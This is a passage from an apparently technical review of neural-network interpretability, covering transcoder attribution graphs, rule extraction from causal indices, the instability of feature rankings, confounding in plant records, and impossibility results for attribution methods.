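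Turner and his co-authors scored each virtual weight by its effect on the output probabilities, which they found quite similar to the earlier corrections. Deleting the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error of about 3.38 nats per token by only 0.01. But roughly half of a random sample of weights improved the predictions at least slightly. They estimate that keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit would take 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing interference makes individual connections easier to read, but it doesn't give a short description of even this tiny model.

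### How faithful the graphs are

In one test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, without error correction, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of prompts. The test is demanding because they had excluded tokens that the model predicted with high confidence and because a mistake in any layer can change the answer. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so that match is not evidence about the mechanism.

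Changing features and observing the effects is more informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers made the same changes in the real model and in the simplified model behind the graph, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew with each further layer and were larger for the sizes of the effects than for their directions. Short paths in a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

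Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment with fixed attention patterns is almost certain to confirm a direct arrow, because the arrow is calculated from the fixed linear connections. The real test is whether effects two or more steps away also occur. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", reversing the features for the final digit 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The graph has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, and the intervention disturbed the first but left the second mostly intact.

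*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, found a more systematic problem. In a small logical network whose true computation was known, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. The transcoder was trained to keep few features active, which encouraged this because skipping intermediate steps uses fewer features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different mechanisms in real language models. Cross-layer transcoders are attractive partly because their paths are short, but some of that simplicity may come from the transcoder rather than the model. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders.

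A transcoder can also become out of date when its model is edited. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a fact stored in a model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score, which measures how much of the explanation runs all the way through features instead of error nodes, fell by a median of about 0.3. The completeness score, which also counts partial explanations, fell by only 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts, so someone who checked only those prompts, or only completeness, could miss the problem.

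### Networks trained to have few weights

Another approach is to train a model that has few paths. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues force most weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then remove the parts of the model that a given task does not need, and often find small circuits with a natural interpretation. Setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models improve the trade-off. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such training takes much more computation than usual, and keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

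*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a language model to automatically test every nonzero weight across the training data, not just on one task. This guards against selecting only the examples that are easy to interpret. A readable circuit can still be wrong, because removing the rest of a network can leave a part that does the task differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori reproduced the main results of Gao's team but found evidence that the extracted circuits do not match what the full model computes.

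### Learned features instead of named inputs

These path sums resemble the causal index except in what the paths connect. An input such as turbidity has a name and a unit before training starts, and it means the same thing in every record. Training a transcoder creates features without names or units, and researchers infer what each one means from the texts on which it is active. They can be wrong even about arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. This avoids the transcoder's errors, but researchers still have to work out what each neuron represents.

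The tokens at the start of a graph have names, but they are not quantities. A token can only be present, absent or replaced by another, so we cannot ask what happens when it rises a little, as an operator can with turbidity.

A concept does not always correspond to a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, so the boxes in their simplified diagrams depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

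## Turning an importance ranking into if-then rules

A causal index gives the direction and strength of an input's influence on an output. An if-then rule also needs a threshold for what counts as "high" and the combination of conditions that determines the conclusion, neither of which follows from a ranking of the inputs.

The reason is easiest to see in a single unit whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and which switches on when their weighted sum reaches a threshold. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, give an example with five inputs, whose weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If the threshold is 0.8, any two inputs are enough. Other thresholds turn the same weights into quite different rules:

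| Threshold | The unit switches on if |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | at least one input is present |
| 0.8 | at least two inputs are present |
| 1.2 | at least three inputs are present |
| 2.0 | all five inputs are present |

In a trained network, the bias sets this threshold. The causal index leaves out the bias, so the same ranking is compatible with an "or" rule, an "and" rule, and any rule in between.

Liu and his co-authors propose an algorithm that derives the rule from both the weights and the threshold. It starts with the input that has the largest weight. If that weight alone reaches the threshold, the input is sufficient, and the algorithm joins it to the rest of the rule with "or". If all the other weights together fall short of the threshold, the input is necessary, and the algorithm joins it with "and". It then repeats the test on the remaining inputs. For example, if the weights are 0.5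 for x1, 0.4 for x2 and 0.1 for each of x3 to x6, and the threshold is 1, the rule is "x1 AND x2 AND at least one of x3 to x6".

When an input is neither sufficient nor necessary, and no "at least k of n" rule fits, the algorithm has to treat the cases with and without that input separately. The rule's length can then grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Hidden layers lengthen the rules further, because each unit's rule has to be substituted into the rules for the next layer.

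Liu and colleagues therefore also compute probabilities, which give shorter but inexact rules. Suppose each input of the last unit is present half the time, independently of the others. The unit is then on in 23 per cent of all cases, 47 per cent of cases with x1, and 94 per cent of cases with both x1 and x2. So the rule "IF x1 THEN on" is wrong more often than right, although x1 has the largest weight.

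### Fuzzy grades as inputs

Baba and colleagues at Hitachi chose the thresholds before training. Their design for a sewage plant uses preset curves to convert each measurement into three grades between 0 and 1, for "low", "usual" and "high". A dissolved-oxygen reading of 0.5, for example, has a grade of 0.9 for "low". The network learns from the grades instead of the raw readings. The causal index between an input grade and an output grade serves as the certainty factor of the rule "if input i is large, output j will be large", and the computer lists the rules with the highest factors first.

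A single index can miss the importance of an input that works best in the middle of its range. Splitting the measurement into grades helps. With three grades, "usual" can have a positive index, and "low" and "high" negative ones. But the cut-offs come from the engineers' curves, so the rules cannot show whether the plant's behaviour actually changes at some other value.

The certainty factor is also not a probability, because a sum of path products has no upper limit. This matters when Baba and colleagues combine rules, because they give a rule with two conditions the average of the two separate factors. An average does not capture the effect of inputs that work only together. For the unit with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on x1 and x2, the combined rule would get 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 for x1 alone, even though requiring x2 as well doubles the share of cases in which the conclusion holds.

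A large plant produces more candidate rules than anyone can check. In *Method of automated learning, an apparatus therefor*, Enbutsu, Baba and colleagues (1995) therefore convert the indices for each output into percentage shares, as Yoon's relative strength does, and suggest ignoring inputs with a share below 5 per cent. This limit suits networks with few inputs, but it would exclude all the inputs in a network with 23 equally influential ones, since each would have a share of 4.3 per cent. They offer the alternative of keeping a fixed number of inputs, such as the top ten.

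In the same patent, the computer checks for existing rules with the same conditions before it accepts a new one. If the conclusions also match, it deletes the duplicate. If they differ, it shows both rules to the operator, who decides which one to keep.

### Average patterns for each class

Another way to supply the missing values is to take them from typical cases. Gedeon and Turner (1993), in *Explaining student grades predicted by a neural network*, trained a network to predict final grades in a large computer science course at the University of New South Wales from marks given during the teaching session. These excluded the exam, which counted for 60 per cent of the grade. Students could use the prediction to improve in time, but only if they knew why the network had predicted that grade.

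Wei (2021), in *Extracting Classification Rules for SARS-CoV-1 from A Neural Network*, restates their procedure. It needs a characteristic pattern for each class, which is the average of all the inputs that the network assigns to that class. To explain a new case, the program then does the following:

1. It finds the characteristic pattern most similar to the case.
2. It lists the inputs with the largest causal indices for the predicted class.
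3. It gives the rules that the case satisfies.
4. It names the next most likely class.

The last step is especially useful to a student, who probably wants to know what separates the predicted grade from the one above it.

A characteristic pattern gives the index a specific point at which to calculate the network's slopes, but it is less suitable as a source of thresholds. If a rule requires an input to exceed the class average, about half the class will usually fail the condition. Averages can also hide a condition completely. In the example network with x2 at 0.5, only values of x1 near zero give a high output. If the values of x1 are spread evenly around zero, their average is zero for both high and low outputs.

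### The symptom data

Xu's *Explain the Predictions with Multiple Rule Inference Methods*, a student paper from the Australian National University, applies this approach to 4,000 patient records, with 1,000 in each of four classes (high blood pressure, normal, pneumonia and SARS). Each record has 23 grades between 0 and 1. Twelve describe slight, moderate or high fever at four times of day, six describe low, medium or high systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and the other five describe nausea and pain. A network with eight hidden units and four outputs classified every test patient correctly.

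Xu then calculated the causal index of every input for every class and kept the three largest in absolute value. A positive index became a condition that the grade exceed a cut-off, and a negative index became a condition that it stay below. These are the resulting rules, with rounded cut-offs:

| Class | High systolic | High diastolic | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | above 0.42 | above 0.42 | low systolic below 0.47 |
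| Normal | below 0.42 | below 0.42 | low systolic above 0.47 |
| Pneumonia | below 0.42 | below 0.42 | low systolic above 0.47 |
| SARS | above 0.42 | above 0.42 | medium diastolic above 0.30 |

The paper reports 100 per cent accuracy for these rules on the test set. But the rules for "normal" and "pneumonia" are identical, so every patient satisfies both or neither. These two classes contain half the patients, with equal numbers in each, so the rules could classify at most half of these patients correctly. Overall accuracy could therefore be at most 75 per cent.

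The other two rules also overlap. According to the ranges Xu lists for each grade in each class, every SARS patient also satisfies the rule for high blood pressure. The medium diastolic grades of patients with high blood pressure run from 0.2 to 0.5, and patients with grades above 0.30 also satisfy the SARS rule. If the grades are spread evenly over that range, even the best order of checking the rules would classify only about 59 per cent of all patients correctly.

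The reported 100 per cent probably comes from counting a patient as correct whenever the rule for their own class applies, without checking the other three rules. Given the same ranges, every patient satisfies the rule for their own class. The figure therefore shows that the rules cover all the patients, but not that they can tell the classes apart. The contradiction check in Hitachi's 1995 patent would have caught the problem, because it looks for rules with the same conditions but different conclusions.

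Xu describes taking the cut-offs from each class's own average, but a given input has the same cut-off in every rule, and all the cut-offs are within 0.01 of the average over all patients. The rules are better this way, because patients with high blood pressure have high-systolic grades between 0.8 and 1, and a cut-off at their own average would have excluded many of them.

### Why separate rankings miss the difference

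None of the four rules uses a fever input, although fever would have easily separated the two identical classes. At 4 pm, the grade for slight fever is at least 0.8 in every normal patient and at most 0.2 in every pneumonia patient.

One cause is duplication among the inputs. Six of the 23 inputs describe blood pressure, and several of those carry almost the same information. If they all have large indices, they fill all three places.

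The other cause is that the index for "normal" describes what raises or lowers the score of that class, not what distinguishes it from pneumonia. Suppose that the indices are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | High systolic | High diastolic | Slight fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −5 | −4 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The top two inputs are the same for both classes, with the same signs, so two-condition rules would be identical. High blood pressure is good evidence against either class, but it does not help choose between them. Ranking the inputs by the difference between the classes puts fever first. The differences are also better in principle, because this network has a softmax output, and with a softmax output only the differences between classes have a fixed meaning.

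Comparing every pair of classes is manageable with four classes, which form six pairs, but a hundred classes form 4,950. With that many, it would make sense to compare each predicted class only with its closest rivals, as the fourth step of Gedeon and Turner's procedure allows.

Wei used the same patient data and got more modest results. The network had only two hidden units and classified all the test patients correctly, but rules based on the causal index matched its classifications in only 57.6 per cent of cases. Wei attributes the low agreement to the fuzzy grades. The grade for "medium" rises and then falls as blood pressure increases, so a low grade can mean either low or high pressure.

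The method of choosing cut-offs probably made the rules worse too. Wei calculated the slopes at the characteristic patterns, where the network is already almost certain. For high blood pressure, none of the slopes exceeded 0.0012. To find a cut-off, Wei moved one input from 0 to 1, held the others at the class average, and looked for the value where the slope approached zero. But a network's answer changes where the slope is large. The rule for SARS requires a medium systolic grade below 0.58 and a medium diastolic grade below 0.61. Since both grades run from 0.5 to 1 among SARS patients, the rule probably excludes most of them.

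Wei then tried a different method. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by recombination and random changes, searched for the two most useful inputs. It chose the medium diastolic grade and the grade for slight fever at 8 pm. A decision tree fitted to the answers of a new network with these two inputs matched that network in every case:

| | More slight fever at 8 pm | Less slight fever at 8 pm |
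|---|---|---|
| Medium diastolic above 0.25 | High blood pressure | SARS |
| Medium diastolic at most 0.25 | Normal | Pneumonia |

The two inputs together identify all four classes, though neither identifies any class alone. The comparison with 57.6 per cent is not quite fair, because the tree describes a smaller network, which was an easier task. Wei also doubts that the rules make medical sense, since a patient with very high diastolic pressure would have a low grade for "medium". Still, the rules show that a correct set needs little information when it combines the right inputs.

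### Ranking first and building rules second

Several other methods begin with an importance ranking. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, GLARE (Generalized Analytic Rule Extraction) ranks the inputs for each output class by the size of the network's weights. DEDEC (from "decision detection") analyses the weights to select which inputs to consider for rules. BRAINNE (Building Representations for AI using Neural Networks) at first handled networks with no hidden layer. Its developers extended it to one hidden layer by feeding the network's outputs back in as additional inputs. They later extended it to rules containing "or", using a network that first groups similar cases.

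These methods save work by narrowing the search for combinations, but they depend on the initial ranking. In the example network, the signed causal index would discard x1 before the search began. Ranking by the size of the weights avoids this, but GLARE ranks inputs separately for each class, which carries the same risk as the symptom rules because two classes can share their most important inputs.

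RxREN, a method based on reverse engineering, identifies the important inputs and then uses the data to find the range of values required for each class. This is a clear improvement on using averages, since a range shows where a class begins and ends. The ranges of the fever grades for normal and pneumonia patients do not overlap.

Separate ranges for each input form a box, but the true region may have another shape. In the example network, with x3 at 0 and x2 at 0.5, the output is above 0.5 only when x1 is between −0.45 and 0.45. With x2 at 2, that range widens to between −1.27 and 1.27. If the data include both values of x2, the combined range for x1 is the wider one, so the box includes the point where x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.5, where the output is only 0.08.

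Hayashi's *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules*, published around the same time as the causal index, uses the weights more carefully. Each unit in the network is true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). To build a rule, the algorithm fixes some inputs and leaves the rest unknown. It accepts a conclusion about a unit only if no values of the unknown inputs could reverse it, which means the weighted sum of the known inputs must be larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown ones.

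If a unit has weights of 5, 2 and 1 and no bias, and x1 is true, the known sum is 5 and the unknown inputs can change it by at most 3, so "IF x1 THEN true" always holds. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, x1 is still the most important input, but it is not enough alone because the others can change the sum by 7. The algorithm then adds x2, the unknown input with the largest weight. With x1 and x2 both true, the known sum is 9 and the remaining input can change it by at most 3, so "IF x1 AND x2 THEN true" always holds. The algorithm adds inputs in order of importance and stops when the unknown inputs can no longer outweigh the known sum.

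Hayashi tried this on 536 hospital patients with one of four disorders of the liver or bile system, using their sex and nine blood tests. The network diagnosed 75.5 per cent of the test patients correctly, compared with 65.0 per cent for a standard statistical method. The algorithm produced 48 rules, 12 for confirming a disease and 36 for excluding one. A selection of 12 rules had an accuracy of 87.7 per cent. Hayashi does not specify which patients the rules were tested on, and the network got all its training patients right, so the rules may not be more accurate than the network.

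Later methods also produced rules with several conditions and a degree of certainty. Ishibuchi and Nii (1997), in *Generating Fuzzy Classification Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, used arithmetic on fuzzy values to extract rules such as "If x1 is small and x2 is large then Class 2", with a certainty of 0.9.

### Fitting rules to the network's answers

Trepan, DeepRED and ECLAIRE fit decision trees to what the network computes, so they do not need an importance ranking. Each path from root to leaf is a rule. The fitting procedure chooses the thresholds and the combinations. Because each case follows exactly one path, two classes cannot end up with the same rule, as they did with the symptom data.

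Trepan fits a single tree to the whole network. DeepRED also fits trees to the hidden units and then has to merge their rules, which can produce a very large number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each condition can be satisfied by four rules about the layer below. Substituting them gives 4³ = 64 rules. If each of these has nine conditions, and four rules about the next layer down can satisfy each one, the total is 64 × 4⁹, or nearly 17 million.

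The running time of DeepRED can grow exponentially with the network's depth and the amount of training data. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe ECLAIRE as a way to overcome this problem. They consider methods like Trepan the most suitable for deep networks, but warn that the rules these methods produce may describe the network incompletely or wrongly. They also think researchers have paid too little attention to removing unnecessary rules after extraction.

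In *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie take up that last task. They trained one network to recognise malignant breast tumours and another to recognise diabetes, fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions, and tried several ways of shortening the resulting lists of rules.

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% accuracy | 77% accuracy |
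| All rules from the tree | 14 rules, 89% | 31 rules, 72% |
| Without the most harmful group of rules | 11 rules, 92% | 28 rules, 73% |
| Selected mainly by the importance of their inputs | 5 rules, 90% | 11 rules, 66% |
| Selected by the Shapley values of the rules | 4 rules, 92% | 8 rules, 73% |

The best short lists come within two percentage points of the network's accuracy on one problem and within four on the other, but their fidelity, or how often they agree with the network, is less certain. In a problem with two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Accuracies of 92 and 94 per cent are therefore compatible with any fidelity between 86 and 98 per cent. For diabetes, accuracies of 73 and 77 per cent are compatible with any fidelity between 50 and 96 per cent, so the eight rules could in principle disagree with the network on half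 the patients.

The breast cancer results also show that ranking inputs first can be misleading. One rule for malignant tumours has a single condition, on a measure of texture to which the tree assigned little importance. Removing this rule reduced the accuracy from 89 to 66 per cent. Another rule used inputs with about 12 times as much total importance, and removing it slightly improved the accuracy. An input's importance is an average over all the cases, so it can be low even when a rule that uses the input is indispensable for one group of patients.

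The small improvements are less reliable than the large losses. Alsowail and colleagues report accuracies consistent with a test set of 171 patients, or 30 per cent of the data. With a test set of that size, the three rules labelled "harmful" were given that label because of one, two and three patients respectively. If the rules were selected using the same patients as the final test, as these figures suggest, the 92 per cent accuracy is probably a little too high.

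### When "if x is large, y is large" is a fair summary

The causal index describes how the output changes with an input, while a rule of this form relates their levels. In the example network, raising x2 always raises the output, so "the larger x2, the larger y" is true everywhere, but "if x2 is large, y is large" can fail. With x2 at 2 and x3 at 0, the output is 1.93 when x1 is 0 but only 0.04 when x1 is 2.

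For this network one can write down the exact rule. Let s = x2 + 0.5x3. Then y is above 0.5 if and only if

cosh(4x1) < 4 sinh(2s) − cosh(2s)

Here sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. When s is at least 1, the condition is roughly |x1| < s/2 + 0.27. So a large x2 leads to a large output only if x1 is within a certain distance of zero, which depends on x2. No fixed cut-offs for the separate inputs reproduce this exactly, though a tree with many steps can come close.

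The simple rule is a fair summary if the direction of x's effect is reliable and a high value of x outweighs the combined effect of the other inputs. The direction is certain to be reliable when all the path products of x have the same sign. Hayashi's comparison of known and unknown weights tests the second condition for all possible values of the other inputs, which is often stricter than necessary. In practice, it is enough to count how often the network's output is high among the records in which x is high. That share should be close to 100 per cent and clearly above the share among all records, because a rule that predicts a high dose is useless if the dose is nearly always high.

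The rule may well pass both tests when the plant is running steadily. It should then include that condition, as in "in normal weather, if turbidity is high, the dose is high".

Interactions make the short form false in different ways. An input may have an effect only in combination with another, as x1 does with x2 in the unit that is on in 47 per cent of the cases with x1. Another input may suppress its effect, as an extreme x1 suppresses the effect of x2 in the example network. The direction of the effect may also depend on a second input, as the direction of x1's effect depends on the sign of x2. Adding a condition corrects the rule in the first two situations. In the third, the user needs two rules with opposite conclusions, and a single signed index does not show that the second rule is needed.

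## Why an influential input need not be a cause

Changing an influential input to the network changes its output, so the name "causal index" fits the network itself. But changing the measured quantity in the plant might have a different effect on the real outcome, or none. An operator who reads the rule "if turbidity is high, the dose is high" may mistake it for a fact about the water, partly because of the name.

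### Inputs that move together

Suppose a plant has two turbidity sensors, x1 and x2, that always give the same reading, and that the correct output equals this reading. A linear network predicts perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1:

| Weights on x1 and x2 | Output when both read 2 | Output when x1 is 2 and x2 is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 2 | 6 |

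In a linear network without hidden units, the weights are the causal indices. In the first row, x2 is irrelevant; in the second, the sensors are equally important; and in the third, x2 has a strong negative influence. More records of the same kind would not help to choose between the three networks, because their outputs differ only when the sensor readings differ from each other.

Two inputs that nearly agree cause almost as much trouble as two that agree exactly. For example, in an ordinary regression on 100 cases, the inputs and the noise might all have a standard deviation of 1, and the true weights might both be 0.5. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.1. If their correlation is 0.99, the standard error is about 0.7, and each estimated weight is negative in about a quarter of samples.

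Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, with a proof checked by the program Lean. When two inputs are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can be faithful to the individual model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. This is because training can produce one good model that relies more on x1 and another that relies more on x2. A faithful ranking has to put x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second, but a stable ranking has to give both models the same order, and a complete ranking cannot declare a tie.

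The proof assumes that such a pair of models exists, and such pairs are common in practice. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of them.

One remedy is to average the importance scores of many models and accept ties. The recommended number of models is 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true gap between two inputs' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. If the gap is half as large as σ, 11 models are enough. The constant 2.71 gives a 5 per cent chance of getting the order wrong if the gaps follow a normal distribution. If the true gap is zero, the inputs are tied, and adding more models cannot establish an order.

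Averaging weights across networks requires care with signs. If one network has weights of 3 and −2 for two sensors and another has −2 and 3, the average weight is 0.5 for each sensor. The average absolute weight is 2.5 for each, although raising both readings by 1 raises either network's output by only 1.

A tie in importance also doesn't show which input is a cause. If the dose of flocculant and the electricity used by the dosing pump always rise together, a network that predicts how clear the water is could rely on either. Averaging importance scores over many networks would rank the two inputs about equally, even though only the flocculant clears the water.

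### Networks of equal accuracy

Retraining can change a ranking even when no two inputs are near-copies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five classification problems. The networks in a pool differed in just one of three things or in all three: their starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). For pairs of networks that had similar accuracy and gave the same answer for the same case, Apicella and colleagues counted how many of the highest-ranked inputs each pair shared.

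Research has found that networks trained on the same problem may rely on different inputs. On the three problems with tabular data, the inputs they relied on generally overlapped least when the networks had different starting weights. The causal index has the same problem because it depends on the final weights.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the function, and neither does reversing the sign of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. These changes don't affect the causal index either, because the path products stay the same. So if two retrained networks have clearly different indices, they usually compute different functions, even if they agree on nearly all the data.

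Intrator and Intrator (1997), in *Robust Interpretation of Neural Network Models*, warned that users may misinterpret a network when its approximation to the true model is less robust. Their later simulation study, *Interpreting neural-network results* (2001), traces the instability to training, which can end in any of many local minima (sets of weights that no small change would improve). They tested their method on data from known models and applied it to a network that predicts death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis.

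They conclude that their method gives reliable interpretations if training includes enough regularisation, meaning restraints that keep a network from fitting noise. They also consider skip-layer connections essential. Such a connection runs directly from an input to an output, and if its weight is u_ki, the causal index becomes

C_ki = u_ki + Σ_j v_kj w_ji

The hidden units then only have to represent departures from a straight line, so training probably has fewer ways to spread the same effect over the weights. But regularisation can make a ranking stable without making it causal. With the two sensors, a penalty on squared weights favours equal weights, and that equality comes from the penalty rather than the data.

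### The range of importance across good models

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes reporting a range for an input's importance instead of a single score. Its measure, model reliance, is a form of permutation importance equal to the expected error after swapping the input's values between random cases, divided by the expected error before. A value of 1 means no reliance. The range runs from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is close to that of a reference model.

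For the sensors, suppose that the shared reading has a variance of 1 and the outcome is this reading plus noise with a variance of 1. A linear model with weight a on x1 and 1 − a on x2 then has a reliance on x1 of

1 + 2a²

This is 1 for a = 0, 1.5 for a = 0.5 and 19 for a = 3. All these models are equally accurate, so the range starts at 1 and has no upper limit unless something limits the weights. If the range for some other input lay entirely above 1, every good model of that type would rely on the input, which is much stronger evidence than a high score in one network.

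Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps x1 only between cases with the same x2. For the sensors, these swaps change nothing, so every model has a conditional reliance of 1 on x1. This is correct, since x1 contains no information that x2 lacks. But x2 also scores 1, so a modeller who dropped every input with a score of 1 would lose both sensors.

They used the range to study COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the models they searched include an accurate one that relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does.

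Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear and some other regression models, but left neural networks as an open problem. Retraining a network 100 times gives a rough substitute, but it finds only the solutions that training tends to reach, so the true range is probably wider.

### Records of past decisions

Hitachi's networks learned from the doses that operators chose, so a high index for temperature means that the operators raised the dose on warm days, whether or not the water needed it.

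A network that predicts the result of the treatment can be even more misleading. Let R be the turbidity of the raw water, D the dose, and T the turbidity after treatment, in suitable units, and suppose that

T = 2R − D

Suppose the turbidity of treated water is T = 2R − D, where R is the turbidity of the raw water and D is the dose of flocculant. Each extra unit of flocculant then makes the treated water one unit clearer. But operators use more flocculant when the river is dirty. If they always set D = R, every record has T = D, and a network with the dose as its only input learns an index of +1. Interpreting that index as a causal effect would imply that flocculant makes water cloudier. The raw turbidity is a confounder, a common cause of the input and the outcome.

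Adding R as an input removes the confounding, but R and D then always agree, like the two sensors, so the index for the dose could still take any value. The records become informative only if operators sometimes depart from their rule. Let D = R + U, where U varies independently of R. A linear network with both inputs can now learn the correct index of −1. Without R, the best-fitting index is

2 / (1 + s²) − 1

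where s² is the variance of U divided by the variance of R. This is +1 if the operators never depart from the rule and 0 if their departures vary as much as the river does. It approaches −1 only when the doses are almost random.

A low prediction error does not show that the index reflects a causal effect. When D = R, the network with the index of +1 predicts every record perfectly, and it will keep doing so until someone uses it to change the dosing.

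### A limit on integrated gradients and Shapley values

An input's effect on the network's own output is easier to determine, but some popular measures cannot reliably do even that. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if the inputs' scores add up to the output at the current point minus the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

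One input is enough to show the problem. Let the current value be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two functions:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x above it

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 for each function. But near x = 1, raising the input raises f and lowers g. If the method is also linear, the example extends to more inputs, because adding separate functions of other inputs does not change this score.

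The theorem covers any rule that uses only an input's score to decide between two descriptions of the model near the current point, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that the rule accepts it. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the rule rejects the first. Then

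specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The result has conditions. The input must be able to vary around the current point, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The possible models must also include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the point and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Tanh networks can only approximate the sharp corners, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, although a close approximation would get nearly the same scores. Linear models are exempt, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is wrong, since the theorem is about methods that have both.)

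The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might still be informative for networks produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight data sets. For changes of up to a tenth of an input's range, they used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes did much better on some tabular data, but no method did well on images.

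The slope always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times near the point. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one input can move the output by 0.01. Their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting this with five random runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs.

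The theorem does not apply to the causal index, but only because the index is not complete in this sense. The index cannot be used to answer such local questions either, as x1 in the example network showed.

### Average causal effects on the output

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, answer such problems by treating the network itself as a causal model. Its inputs cause the hidden units, which cause the output. To find the effect of input x_i at the value α, they set it to α in every case, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the output. From this they subtract a baseline:

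ACE(α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline

ACE stands for average causal effect, and "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. The usual baseline is the same average taken over all values of α in the input's range.

In the example network, with x2 at 0.5, x3 at 0 and x1 ranging from −1 to 1, the baseline is 0.48. The average causal effect of x1 is 0.45 at x1 = 0 and −0.40 at either end. These values show the hump that the causal index does not capture.

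Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden cause. Setting one input then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the calculation gives a partial dependence plot shifted to an average height of zero. Because this plot averages over cases, opposite effects in different cases can still cancel. The method can rightly be called causal, but only with respect to the network's output.

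In one of their own experiments, they trained a network to classify long sequences in which only the first three elements determined the class. The network was 98.94 per cent accurate, but the third element had an average causal effect of zero. To check this, they replaced one element at a time with random values in a million sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed nine, and replacing the third changed none. The method was right about the network, but anyone using it to find out what determines the class would have missed the third element. Integrated gradients gave that element a positive score, which was wrong about the network but happened to match how the data were generated.

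### When inputs cause one another

If one input influences another, changing the first in the real world changes both. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) divides the average causal effect into a direct part, with the affected inputs held at their old values, and an indirect part that passes through them. Suppose a bank's network scores applicants by income minus three times expenses, and people spend half of any extra income. One more unit of income has a direct effect of +1 and an indirect effect of −1.5, so the score falls by 0.5, but the causal index for income is +1, the same as the direct effect.

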